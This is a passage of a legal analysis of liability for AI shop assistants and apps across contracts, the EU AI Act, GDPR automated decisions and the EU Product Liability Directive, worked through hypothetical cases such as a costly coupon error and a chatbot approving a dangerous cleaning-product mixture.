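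The argument from price depends heavily on how often losses occur. If one shop in a hundred suffered a £3,400 loss each year, full compensation would cost the developer an average of £34 per shop, or about 6% of the assumed fee. At one shop in ten, it would cost £340, more than half the fee. Developers can judge the true rate much better than merchants because they can see failures across all their customers. The stronger argument for a cap is the risk of a thousand simultaneous claims, which a small company could not pay even if its price covered the average loss. Insurance might cover that risk, but the developer would have to pay for it.

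The argument from control is good for settings that the merchant can see and change, but poor for a system prompt it can't read or a model update it never hears about. A merchant could, and probably should, ask a support app fifty questions before switching it on, but it would most likely miss a rare error, as would Shopify's reviewers. A small merchant also can't bargain for more protection, since it must accept the standard terms or go without the app. The caps also apply equally to very different mistakes, so a developer that forgot to set a maximum discount owes no more than one that took all but one of the reasonable precautions.

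### Legal limits in Britain and Canada

The main British control on such terms is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. When a business deals on its own written standard terms, any clause that excludes or limits its liability for breaking the contract must be reasonable, and the business must prove that it is. Courts look at the circumstances when the parties made the contract, including their bargaining strength. If the clause caps liability at a fixed sum, courts also consider the business's resources and whether it could have insured itself.

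Courts do not always enforce a cap on liability, as two software cases show. In 1996 the Court of Appeal refused to let the computer company ICL rely on a £100,000 cap after an error in its software cost a council several times as much. ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. In 2001 the same court upheld a cap at roughly the price of the software against a claim for about £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract on equal terms.

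The coupon shop is closer to the council in bargaining strength, since it clicked to accept terms that nobody would have changed for it. But the developer may lack ICL's resources. A court could well reject a £600 cap used by a well-funded, insured app company and accept the same cap from a two-person business. If the cap fails, the court does not replace it with a more reasonable figure, and the shop can claim its whole £3,400. That sum is well below the £10,000 limit for most small claims in England and Wales, so the shop could challenge the cap without spending much on lawyers.

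This protection mostly disappears when a contract uses foreign law, because the 1977 Act does not generally override a genuine choice of another country's law between businesses. Shopify chooses Ontario law for all its merchants and sends disputes with British and European shops to the Irish courts. An English shop challenging Shopify's exclusion of liability would therefore have to ask an Irish judge to apply Ontario law. Anthropic's contracts with customers in Britain and the European Economic Area use Irish law, which lets businesses exclude the implied promise of skill and care in a service contract far more freely than English law does.

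Canadian courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain between parties of unequal strength. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a standard clause that required an Uber Eats driver in Ontario to pay about US$14,500 to begin arbitration in the Netherlands. A shop could try the same argument against Shopify. Its chances look modest, because clauses like Shopify's are common in business software contracts and don't so plainly prevent a shop from bringing a claim.

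### Legal limits in Germany and the EU

German law is much stricter. Its civil code lets courts strike out a standard term that puts the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage, even in contracts between businesses. A supplier generally cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. If it breaches a core duty of the contract through ordinary negligence, its standard terms may cap its liability no lower than the typical, foreseeable loss, and a cap of a year's fees will often be lower than that. German courts remove an unfair clause entirely rather than trim it to what would have been allowed, and the ordinary statutory rules then apply.

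If the coupon shop and the app developer were both German and used German law, the shop might therefore recover its full loss from a careless developer. The developer's contract with Anthropic would still be under Irish law, with a cap of twelve months' fees, so the developer could not pass on any loss above that cap. Any rule that protects the weaker party in one contract but not in the next has this drawback. App developers are often small businesses too, and they can't rewrite a model provider's terms, just as a shop can't rewrite theirs.

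A 2019 EU regulation on fairness for businesses that use online platforms requires clear terms, advance notice of most changes and reasons when a platform suspends a business, but it does not restrict liability caps. Shopify's *P2B Complaint Form* lets EU merchants complain under this regulation, including about technical problems with Shopify's services, and Commerce offers to take part in voluntary mediation. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so a merchant should check that it still applies before relying on it.

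The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another, including terms that exclude liability for gross negligence. But these rules cover only terms about data access, data use and related obligations. They might help a merchant whose app developer disclaimed all liability for deliberately misusing the shop's sales records, but they don't cover terms that exclude liability for an app's bad decisions, such as giving away stock. Where the EU AI Act requires written agreements between suppliers, those agreements cover information and technical help, not who pays for a loss.

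### Claims by people outside the contracts

The shopper hasn't agreed to the terms between the merchant, the developer, Shopify and the model provider, so those businesses cannot use them to limit what the shopper may claim. Suppose a support app wrongly tells a shopper that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes injure her. If the law gives her a claim against the model provider, she can claim her full loss, even if the provider has capped its liability to the developer at £40,000.

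The indemnity matters only after the model provider has paid the customer. The provider may then be able to recover the money from the developer under their contract, but only if the developer can pay. If the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes, the provider would bear the loss despite the indemnity.

The merchant is also an outsider to the contract between developer and model provider, and might try to sue the provider directly for negligence. The provider's cap would not bind the shop any more than it binds the shopper. But the coupon shop has suffered pure economic loss, and English courts are reluctant to let a business bypass the chain of contracts to recover it. In 1988 the Court of Appeal refused to let a building contractor sue a glass manufacturer, with which it had no contract, for its financial losses. The contractor had arranged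 to buy the glass through a subcontractor, and the court expected it to pursue its claim through the subcontractor too. A court would probably also refuse a claim by a shop that bought its AI through an app developer.

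## What duties do the EU AI Act and data protection law give each party?

Large businesses in the chain can use contracts to pass losses to small ones. They cannot pass on regulatory duties so easily, because a public authority can usually enforce a duty whatever the parties have agreed. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act would not have helped the shop in the coupon case, because it doesn't require an ordinary shop chatbot to be accurate or to offer sensible discounts. An 80% coupon probably breaks none of its rules. The Act is much stricter when a shop uses AI to decide who may pay later, and a small merchant can then have the same duties as a software company.

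The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act also covers a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, but generally not if that use was unforeseeable. A British shop whose chatbot answers customers in France therefore has to comply, while one that sells only in Britain does not. The guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission approved the English text on 20 July 2026 and has since published the other language versions (*Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026).

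### Chatbots, prices and credit

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what businesses use them for. Dozens of rules may apply to a tool that scores borrowers and almost none to a tool that recommends shoes, even if both use the same language model.

The AI Act sets no special duties for recommendations, stock forecasts or most pricing tools, though other laws still apply. EU consumer law, for example, requires a shop to tell customers when it has personalised a price by automated means. Under the Act, a support chatbot must identify itself as AI. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, but covers pricing only for life and health insurance.

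DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. An app that decides whether a shopper may buy a sofa in three instalments would probably count as assessing creditworthiness, even if the shop doesn't consider this lending. The entry covers only natural persons, so a wholesaler can use AI to check the creditworthiness of limited companies without these duties.

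ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that tools for detecting financial fraud have their own exemption, though a customer whose order is wrongly blocked by a fraud filter may be no better off than one who fails a credit check. The Act also exempts tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as software that sorts documents. But a tool that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their finances or reliability, never qualifies for that exemption. An app that files customers' bank statements might escape the high-risk rules, but an app that turns those statements into a score would not.

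### What each business must do

| Party | Usual role under the Act | Duties for a support chatbot | Extra duties for a credit-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | AI Act provider of the model | Document the model and tell developers what it can and cannot do | Agree in writing how it will help the tool's developer |
| App developer | AI Act provider of the app | Make the chatbot identify itself and mark generated content | Manage risks, check data, test accuracy, allow human oversight, register the tool |
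| Merchant | Deployer | Help staff understand AI | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool, keep logs, inform customers, assess the effect on their rights |
| Platform | None, if it only hosts | None | Possibly some checks as a distributor |

Article 53 requires a model provider to document how it trained and tested its model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and inform developers of the model's capabilities and limits. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Article 55 duties concern large-scale harm, such as damage to public health or security, rather than errors such as a wrong answer about refunds. According to the European Commission's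 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties in both articles have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

The model provider's duty to inform developers is the most useful of these to a merchant, but the information may never reach the merchant. The Act does not require the developer of an ordinary chatbot to pass it on. The developer of a credit tool, however, must write instructions for the merchant that state the tool's accuracy and known risks. That developer also certifies its own compliance, because only some biometric systems among the uses in Annex III need an outside assessor.

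A merchant with a support chatbot has very little to do. Until July 2026, it had to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. Since then, it has only had to take measures to support their understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

A merchant that uses AI to score its customers' creditworthiness has much more to do. Article 26 requires it to have a competent person oversee the tool, use relevant input data, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell customers that it is using the tool. Before using the tool, it must also assess how the tool could affect people's fundamental rights. Most private businesses are exempt, but Article 27 expressly includes those that use AI to assess creditworthiness. A refused customer can ask the merchant to explain the tool's role in the decision, which the merchant may struggle to do without the developer's help.

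According to the European Commission, a platform that only hosts other companies' AI content is not a deployer under the AI Act. If a platform offers merchants an AI assistant under its own name, it becomes the provider of that assistant under the Act. An app marketplace might count as a distributor of the credit tools it lists, and would then have to check that they carry the required conformity mark and instructions.

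The Act also divides supervision between national authorities, which supervise most shop apps, and the Commission, which alone supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an app as well if the same company or group makes both the app and the model. When a fault arises from the combination of a small developer's app and a large company's model, two authorities may therefore each be responsible for only part of the problem.

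### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required interactive AI systems to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the AI Act provider, usually the app developer, not the merchant. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, a notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". In the EU, Quinn, the chatbot that offered to buy back a BMW in Toronto, would have needed a clear notice. Its developer would normally have had to build this in, although the dealership had to deal with the customer.

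Under the guidelines, the AI Act provider is responsible throughout the system's life, whoever uses it, so a developer that lets merchants switch off the notice takes a risk.

AI agents that negotiate or buy things must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. The duty does not cover exchanges between machines that no person is meant to see. For example, a customer's shopping agent can order from a shop's software without disclosing this, but it must disclose it if it emails the owner to ask for a discount.

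The developer must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that its system generates. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. William Fry says that a developer may rely on the model provider's marking but remains responsible for showing that it works. The developer therefore needs the provider to promise that the marking works, and the earlier comparison of standard terms suggests that a small developer will struggle to get that promise.

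Merchants have their own duty to label deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that could pass as genuine. A shop that generates a video of a celebrity wearing its coat must label the video visibly, because the developer's invisible mark is not enough. If the shop commissions the advertisement from an agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI, the European Commission does not regard the shop as a deployer.

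### Banned ways of selling

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A business can break them without intending the distortion. The bans cover selling such a system and using it, so the developer and the merchant may each be at fault.

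The requirement of significant harm excludes most misleading or high-pressure sales tactics. A sales assistant that falsely says only two coats are left may cost a customer €60, which is a matter for ordinary consumer law. An assistant that identifies shoppers in debt and steers them towards expensive credit is much more likely to fall under the ban.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which affects fashion shops that offer virtual try-on apps. Ordinary try-on images are lawful. But the developer breaks the ban if the app lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce nude images. The merchant breaks the ban only by using the app to create intimate images without consent. The European Parliament and Council state that the ban does not apply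 to a lawful user merely because the developer left out safeguards. This division reflects who controls the app's design, since a merchant renting a standard app cannot build the safeguards itself.

### How a merchant or developer takes over the heavier duties

The AI Act provider of a high-risk system has far more to do than the merchant that uses it. Article 25 sets out when another business takes on those duties. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a merchant or app developer becomes the AI Act provider if it does any of the following:

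- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The parties may agree that someone else will carry out the duties.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original compliance assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses examples from recruitment to show how uncertain this test is. An employer might lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings the vendor supplied, or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Either change could alter who gets an interview, and whether it is substantial depends largely on what the vendor's assessment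 anticipated. A merchant that lowers a credit app's pass mark would face the same uncertainty, though the developer could remove much of that uncertainty by assessing the whole range of settings in advance.

Once another business has taken over as the AI Act provider of a system, the original company no longer has that role for that system. But it must help its successor by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out this list and introduced fines for companies that do not cooperate. They also kept a generous exemption, under which the original company owes no help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

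Article 25 separately requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, access and help it needs. The amendments added AI models to the list of supplies covered. Schnurr points out that this rule has no matching exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether a model provider that does so must still help a developer that builds a credit tool on its model. The wording favours the developer, because the exception applies only to the paragraph on cooperation with a successor. In practice, though, a model provider whose terms forbid credit scoring can end the developer's access.

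### A merchant renames a chatbot

A clothing shop that installs a standard support app and calls it "Ask Anna" is most likely just a deployer under the AI Act, and the app developer must still make sure that customers know Anna is AI. Article 25 does not make the shop a provider, because its rule on names covers only high-risk systems. The Act's general definition of a provider also includes a business that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, but the shop bought a finished app.

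If the shop pays a contractor to build Anna, as the German cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify said it had done with its chatbot, the shop is the AI Act provider and must see to the notice itself. The European Commission also says that a company becomes the AI Act provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. Uploading a returns policy for the app to consult probably does not count as modifying it, since the developer meant shops to use the app that way.

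A merchant that renames a credit-scoring tool and offers it as its own "Easy Pay" check takes on the full duties for a high-risk system, unless its contract leaves them with the developer. The merchant should insist on such a clause before changing the name.

### A developer fine-tunes a model

App developers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on their own examples, such as past customer chats. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Act doesn't explain when this makes the developer responsible for the model itself. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer becomes the AI Act provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing operations used in the original training. If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third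 of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

A typical app developer will stay far below these thresholds. If it fine-tunes a model three times on 10,000 chats of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, it processes 30 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With 100 billion parameters, the fine-tuning takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even the lower of the two substitute thresholds is more than 1,800 times that number.

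Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A little training on chats in which salespeople readily give discounts might make a model offer them much more often. But lowering the computing-power threshold would help shops and their customers little, because the duties it triggers mainly concern documentation and copyright. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that these duties cover only the modification, for example the new training data. The developer is already the AI Act provider of the app it sells, whether or not it has fine-tuned the model.

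### A shop asks a general assistant who may pay later

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop in Lyon pastes customers' order histories into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks which customers may pay in instalments. The assistant's maker did not offer it as a credit tool, so the shop has arguably changed its intended purpose by using it as one. From 2 December 2027, the shop could therefore be both the deployer and the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

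The shop would have to document software it cannot inspect, test the assistant's accuracy and declare that the system complies with the Act. Small businesses may use a simplified documentation form and simpler quality procedures, but a shop with five employees still could not realistically meet these requirements. If the assistant's maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it does not have to cooperate with the shop that takes over its duties. The owner would do better to leave the decision to a specialist pay-later company or make it without AI.

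Schnurr's recruitment examples suggest where the line might fall. A company that builds a tool on a general-purpose system to filter and rank job applicants clearly becomes the AI Act provider. The position is less clear if its staff merely use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A shop that asks for a yes or no on each customer looks more like the company with the ranking tool. One that asks only for a summary of late payments has a better argument that it has not changed the assistant's purpose. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into AI Act providers. (CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.)

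The shop might also avoid being the provider because of how the maker markets its assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's examples or advertising promoted them. If the maker's website showed a shopkeeper using the assistant to vet customers who want to pay in instalments, the maker would be the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and the Lyon shop only a deployer. This is a sensible way to stop companies from advertising a use and disowning it in the small print, but a shop may need to study another company's marketing to learn its own legal duties. The draft dates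 from May 2026, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

AI agents make the question harder because they can choose their own steps towards a goal. Suppose a merchant tells an agent to reduce unpaid invoices. The agent looks through payment records and withdraws the instalment option from customers it expects to pay late. It is now assessing creditworthiness, although neither its maker nor the merchant chose that use. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance on who should be responsible.

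The merchant is probably still the deployer, since the European Commission says that a deployer does not need technical control if it decides how and for what purpose to use the system. Making the merchant the AI Act provider too would punish it for a change it did not choose. A fairer rule might apply a provider's duties only once the merchant knew, or should have known, what the agent was doing and let it continue. The agent's maker could help by requiring approval before the agent changes who can get credit.

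### When a credit score is itself the decision

Data protection law already covers automated credit decisions, regardless of when the AI Act's rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a business bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The business may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the business relies on contract or consent, the person can demand a human review.

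In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. It outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

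The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not formally taken, and the lender would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

An app developer could be in SCHUFA's position if it scores shoppers for many merchants and they follow its scores almost automatically. It would then need its own legal ground for the decision and have to explain the decision to the shopper. A February 2025 judgment (C-203/22) requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so providing a complex formula is not enough. A developer that gets its scores from a language model may find this hard, because the explanation a model generates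 for an answer does not always match how it produced the answer.

Article 22 binds "controllers", the businesses that decide why and how to use personal data, so the judgment does not apply to every developer. A developer that runs a scoring tool strictly on one shop's instructions is usually a "processor", and the shop remains responsible for the decision. If the developer pools payment records from hundreds of shops and designs the score itself, it looks much more like SCHUFA. The merchant cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every score, because human involvement has to be meaningful.

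### Dates and fines

The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some toys. The European Parliament and Council postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Some credit tools will be exempt for longer, because the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the developer first sold that type and model, so a developer could launch a credit tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new shops. Apps built on language models change often, which should limit the exemption, but a developer may argue that its supplier's routine model update did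 not change the design of its own tool.

The maximum fines are lower for small firms. A large company that breaks the rules on transparency or high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized business, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A shop with a turnover of €500,000 could therefore pay at most €15,000, or €35,000 for a practice that Article 5 bans, where the rate is 7%. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, except for banned practices.

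The GDPR has no such discount, and breaking Article 22 can cost even a small shop up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. An authority must keep the fine proportionate, so a small shop would pay far less. But a merchant that uses automated credit checks still has more to worry about from data protection law, which already applies, than from the AI Act.

### Compensation for the customer

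The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but gives them no right to damages, and any fines go to public funds. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue under national rules on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove the breach and the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A shopper who believes a credit tool discriminated against her must therefore rely on existing law to obtain the developer's tests and logs.

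A breach of the AI Act may still help her in a national court, for instance as evidence of carelessness. Consumer associations, such as the one that sued Aesthetify, can also bring representative actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers. They can ask a court to stop the breach, but can get compensation only where another law provides for it, as the EU's product liability rules do for certain harm from defective software.

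The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for distress as well as financial loss if they can show that a breach caused the harm. If an unlawful automated check forced a shopper into a more expensive loan, she could claim the extra cost. If the shop and the app developer were both responsible for the damage, they would be jointly and severally liable to her, though a liability cap in their contract might limit how much the one that paid could recover from the other.

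## When does EU product liability reach the developer, model provider or platform?

The AI Act gives customers no right to damages, but EU product liability law gives one to people injured by a defective product. Liability is strict. EU countries have had such rules since the 1980s, but lawyers long disagreed about whether they covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by listing software as a product. An app developer or model provider may therefore owe compensation to a shopper who has never heard of it. The directive does not help the coupon shop, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not other financial losses.

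### Where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that a business first makes available in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. An app that went on sale in 2025 might come under the new rules in 2027 if its developer switches to a different model then.

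Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria's had not yet received a government bill by 4 December.

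The delay matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a chatbot's advice injures a shopper in Seville before Spain has a new law, she will have to rely on the old one, which Spanish courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. Northern Ireland will adopt the new rules too, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The rest of the UK keeps a 1987 Act based on the old directive, but a British developer that sells its app to shops in the EU is subject to the new rules there.

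### The app as a product and the model as a component

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the buyer's own computer or on a remote server for a monthly fee, and its developer is the manufacturer. A shop's support app is therefore a product, and the app developer is liable for its defects.

The model inside the app is most likely a component, which the directive defines as any item, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects with it. This is probably true even if the provider supplies the model only as a service. Software supplied as a service is still software under the directive, and a digital service also counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, as when a support app needs the model to answer customers. No court has yet applied the definition to a language model.

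If a defective model makes an app defective, the injured person can claim against both the model provider and the app developer. The developer is liable for the model as well as its own code because it chose to build the model into the app.

EU product liability law exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a developer builds its app on a model that a university gives away, the developer is liable for the model's defects and the university is not. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services would struggle to use the exemption, because supplying a model for free can still be commercial.

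### Injury, property and data, but not lost money

Only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. They can also recover lost pay and medical bills that result from such harm. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new rules have no minimum, so a person can claim for a ruined €60 jumper.

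The exclusions for professional use are stricter for data than for property. If a shop's AI assistant recommends the wrong charger and it burns out a laptop that a freelance designer uses for work and for watching films, she can claim for the laptop, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. She can also claim for lost family photographs if she has no backup, but not for her clients' files.

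The coupon shop's claim fails because its £3,400 loss is purely economic. Nobody was hurt, and the goods reached the customer undamaged. If the shop is a company, the claim also fails because the shop isn't a natural person. A sole trader is a natural person, but the loss would still be purely economic.

Most other complaints about commercial AI fail for the same reason. Moffatt's claim for an airfare would have been outside the directive. A shopper's claim that a credit tool refused her because of her ethnic origin would also be outside it, because discrimination alone does not count as damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, whose sellers are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

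### Two cleaning products

Suppose instead that a household shop's AI assistant gives dangerous product advice. A woman in Germany asks it whether she can mix a bleach-based mould remover with an acidic limescale remover, and it tells her that the two are safe together. She buys both, mixes them in her bathroom and breathes in chlorine gas. Her treatment, three weeks of lost pay and damages for pain come to €20,000. The assistant is an app that went on sale in January 2027, and its eight-person developer built it on a large company's model.

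Both bottles worked as they should and carried proper warnings, so her claim has to be about the assistant. The biggest obstacle is that, according to the directive's recitals (the explanatory passages at the start), information is not a product, and the content of digital files, such as e-books, is excluded. The developer would argue that its app worked perfectly as software and merely conveyed wrong information.

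A 2021 ruling under the old directive supports the developer. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the characteristics of the printed paper.

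The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a columnist wrote the horseradish tip and the newspaper only carried it, whereas the app's own software generated the assistant's answer. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". Answering questions is also the app's whole purpose, so the quality of its answers is hard to separate from the app's characteristics. Under another recital, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The developer could reply that this passage would still apply to robots and self-driving cars even if it did not cover chatbot advice. The customer has the better argument, but until the Court of Justice rules on the question, any claim over a chatbot's advice could fail on this issue.

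### Proving the defect and the cause

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, and a customer asking a household shop about mixing cleaners is easy to foresee. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the developer from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The customer, however, could not prove a defect just by showing that a newer model gets the answer right, because a better product doesn't make the older one defective.

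The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. She would want the system prompt, the developer's safety tests, the version of the model that answered her and any similar complaints. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in a form she can understand.

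This right applies only against a defendant, and national law decides whether other businesses must hand over evidence. If she sues only the developer, she may not get the model provider's test results or the shop's record of the chat. That record may be the only copy, so she would do well to take a screenshot of the chat.

The court must presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

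- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- The app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. (A breach of the AI Act could count, though the Act has few such rules for ordinary chatbots.)
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Union gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
- Proof would be excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect is likely.

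The rule on excessive difficulty helps her most. She doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove. Faegre Drinker points out that Sweden and Finland left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, which could make the presumption even easier to obtain there. She might also argue that approving a mixture of bleach and acid is an obvious malfunction, but the developer would answer that every such app occasionally gives a wrong reply in normal operation.

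Causation requires that the answer led her to mix the products and that the gas injured her. If the app was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a chat log showing that she was already coughing when she asked her question.

Her own carelessness can reduce or remove her compensation. The developer will point to the labels, but she can answer that she asked the assistant because she was unsure, and the Hamm court's view of how far consumers trust computers would support her. Mistakes by other businesses don't reduce what a liable company owes her. If the merchant had uploaded a muddled product sheet that contributed to a defective app's answer, the developer would still owe her the full amount.

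### Updates, unknown risks and blame for the design

The maker of a kettle can escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the kettle left its control. A software company can't use this defence for defects caused by updates within its control, which include updates from someone else that it consented to. Suppose the model provider released a new version in March and only that version approves the dangerous mixture. The developer probably consented to the change by building on a model that its supplier updates at will. If so, it would be liable for an error it didn't make or see. That is harsh on a company with eight staff, but the customer had even less chance of knowing about the update.

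A manufacturer is also not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for language models, which are well known to make things up. Finland's draft omits the defence.

The model provider has a more useful defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the developer used the system prompt to instruct the model to reassure hesitant customers and never send them elsewhere for advice, the provider could argue that those instructions caused the error. Without such a prompt, the provider could still argue that an app for household shops needed a filter for questions about chemicals. The developer would reply that a competent model should warn against mixing bleach and acid. Both companies would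 be liable if the app needed a filter and the model was also defective.

### Which businesses the customer can sue

| Business | When the injured person can sue it | In the cleaning example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective, perhaps because of a component it built in | App developer |
| Component manufacturer | Its defective component made the product defective | Model provider |
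| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | An EU company that brings in a foreign app or model |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | None, since it handles physical goods |
| Distributor | The customer can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails within a month to name one or its own supplying distributor | Possibly the merchant |
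| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if it appears to be the seller or to control the seller | Usually none |

The customer may sue the developer, the model provider or both. The businesses in the lower rows mainly ensure that she has someone to sue within the EU.

The merchant's place in the table is uncertain. A shop that lets customers use its assistant may be a distributor supplying the app to them, or it may simply be using the app itself. If it is a distributor, it can normally avoid liability by naming the German developer. But if the developer is in Canada and has no EU importer or representative, the shop may have nobody suitable to name and, on a literal reading, could be liable for the whole €20,000. Merchants therefore have good reason to ask which company in the EU is responsible for a foreign app before they install it.

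Denmark's draft goes further by making distributors separately liable. According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, a distributor would have to compensate the injured person unless it could prove that neither it nor anyone before it in the supply chain had been careless.

### Three kinds of platform

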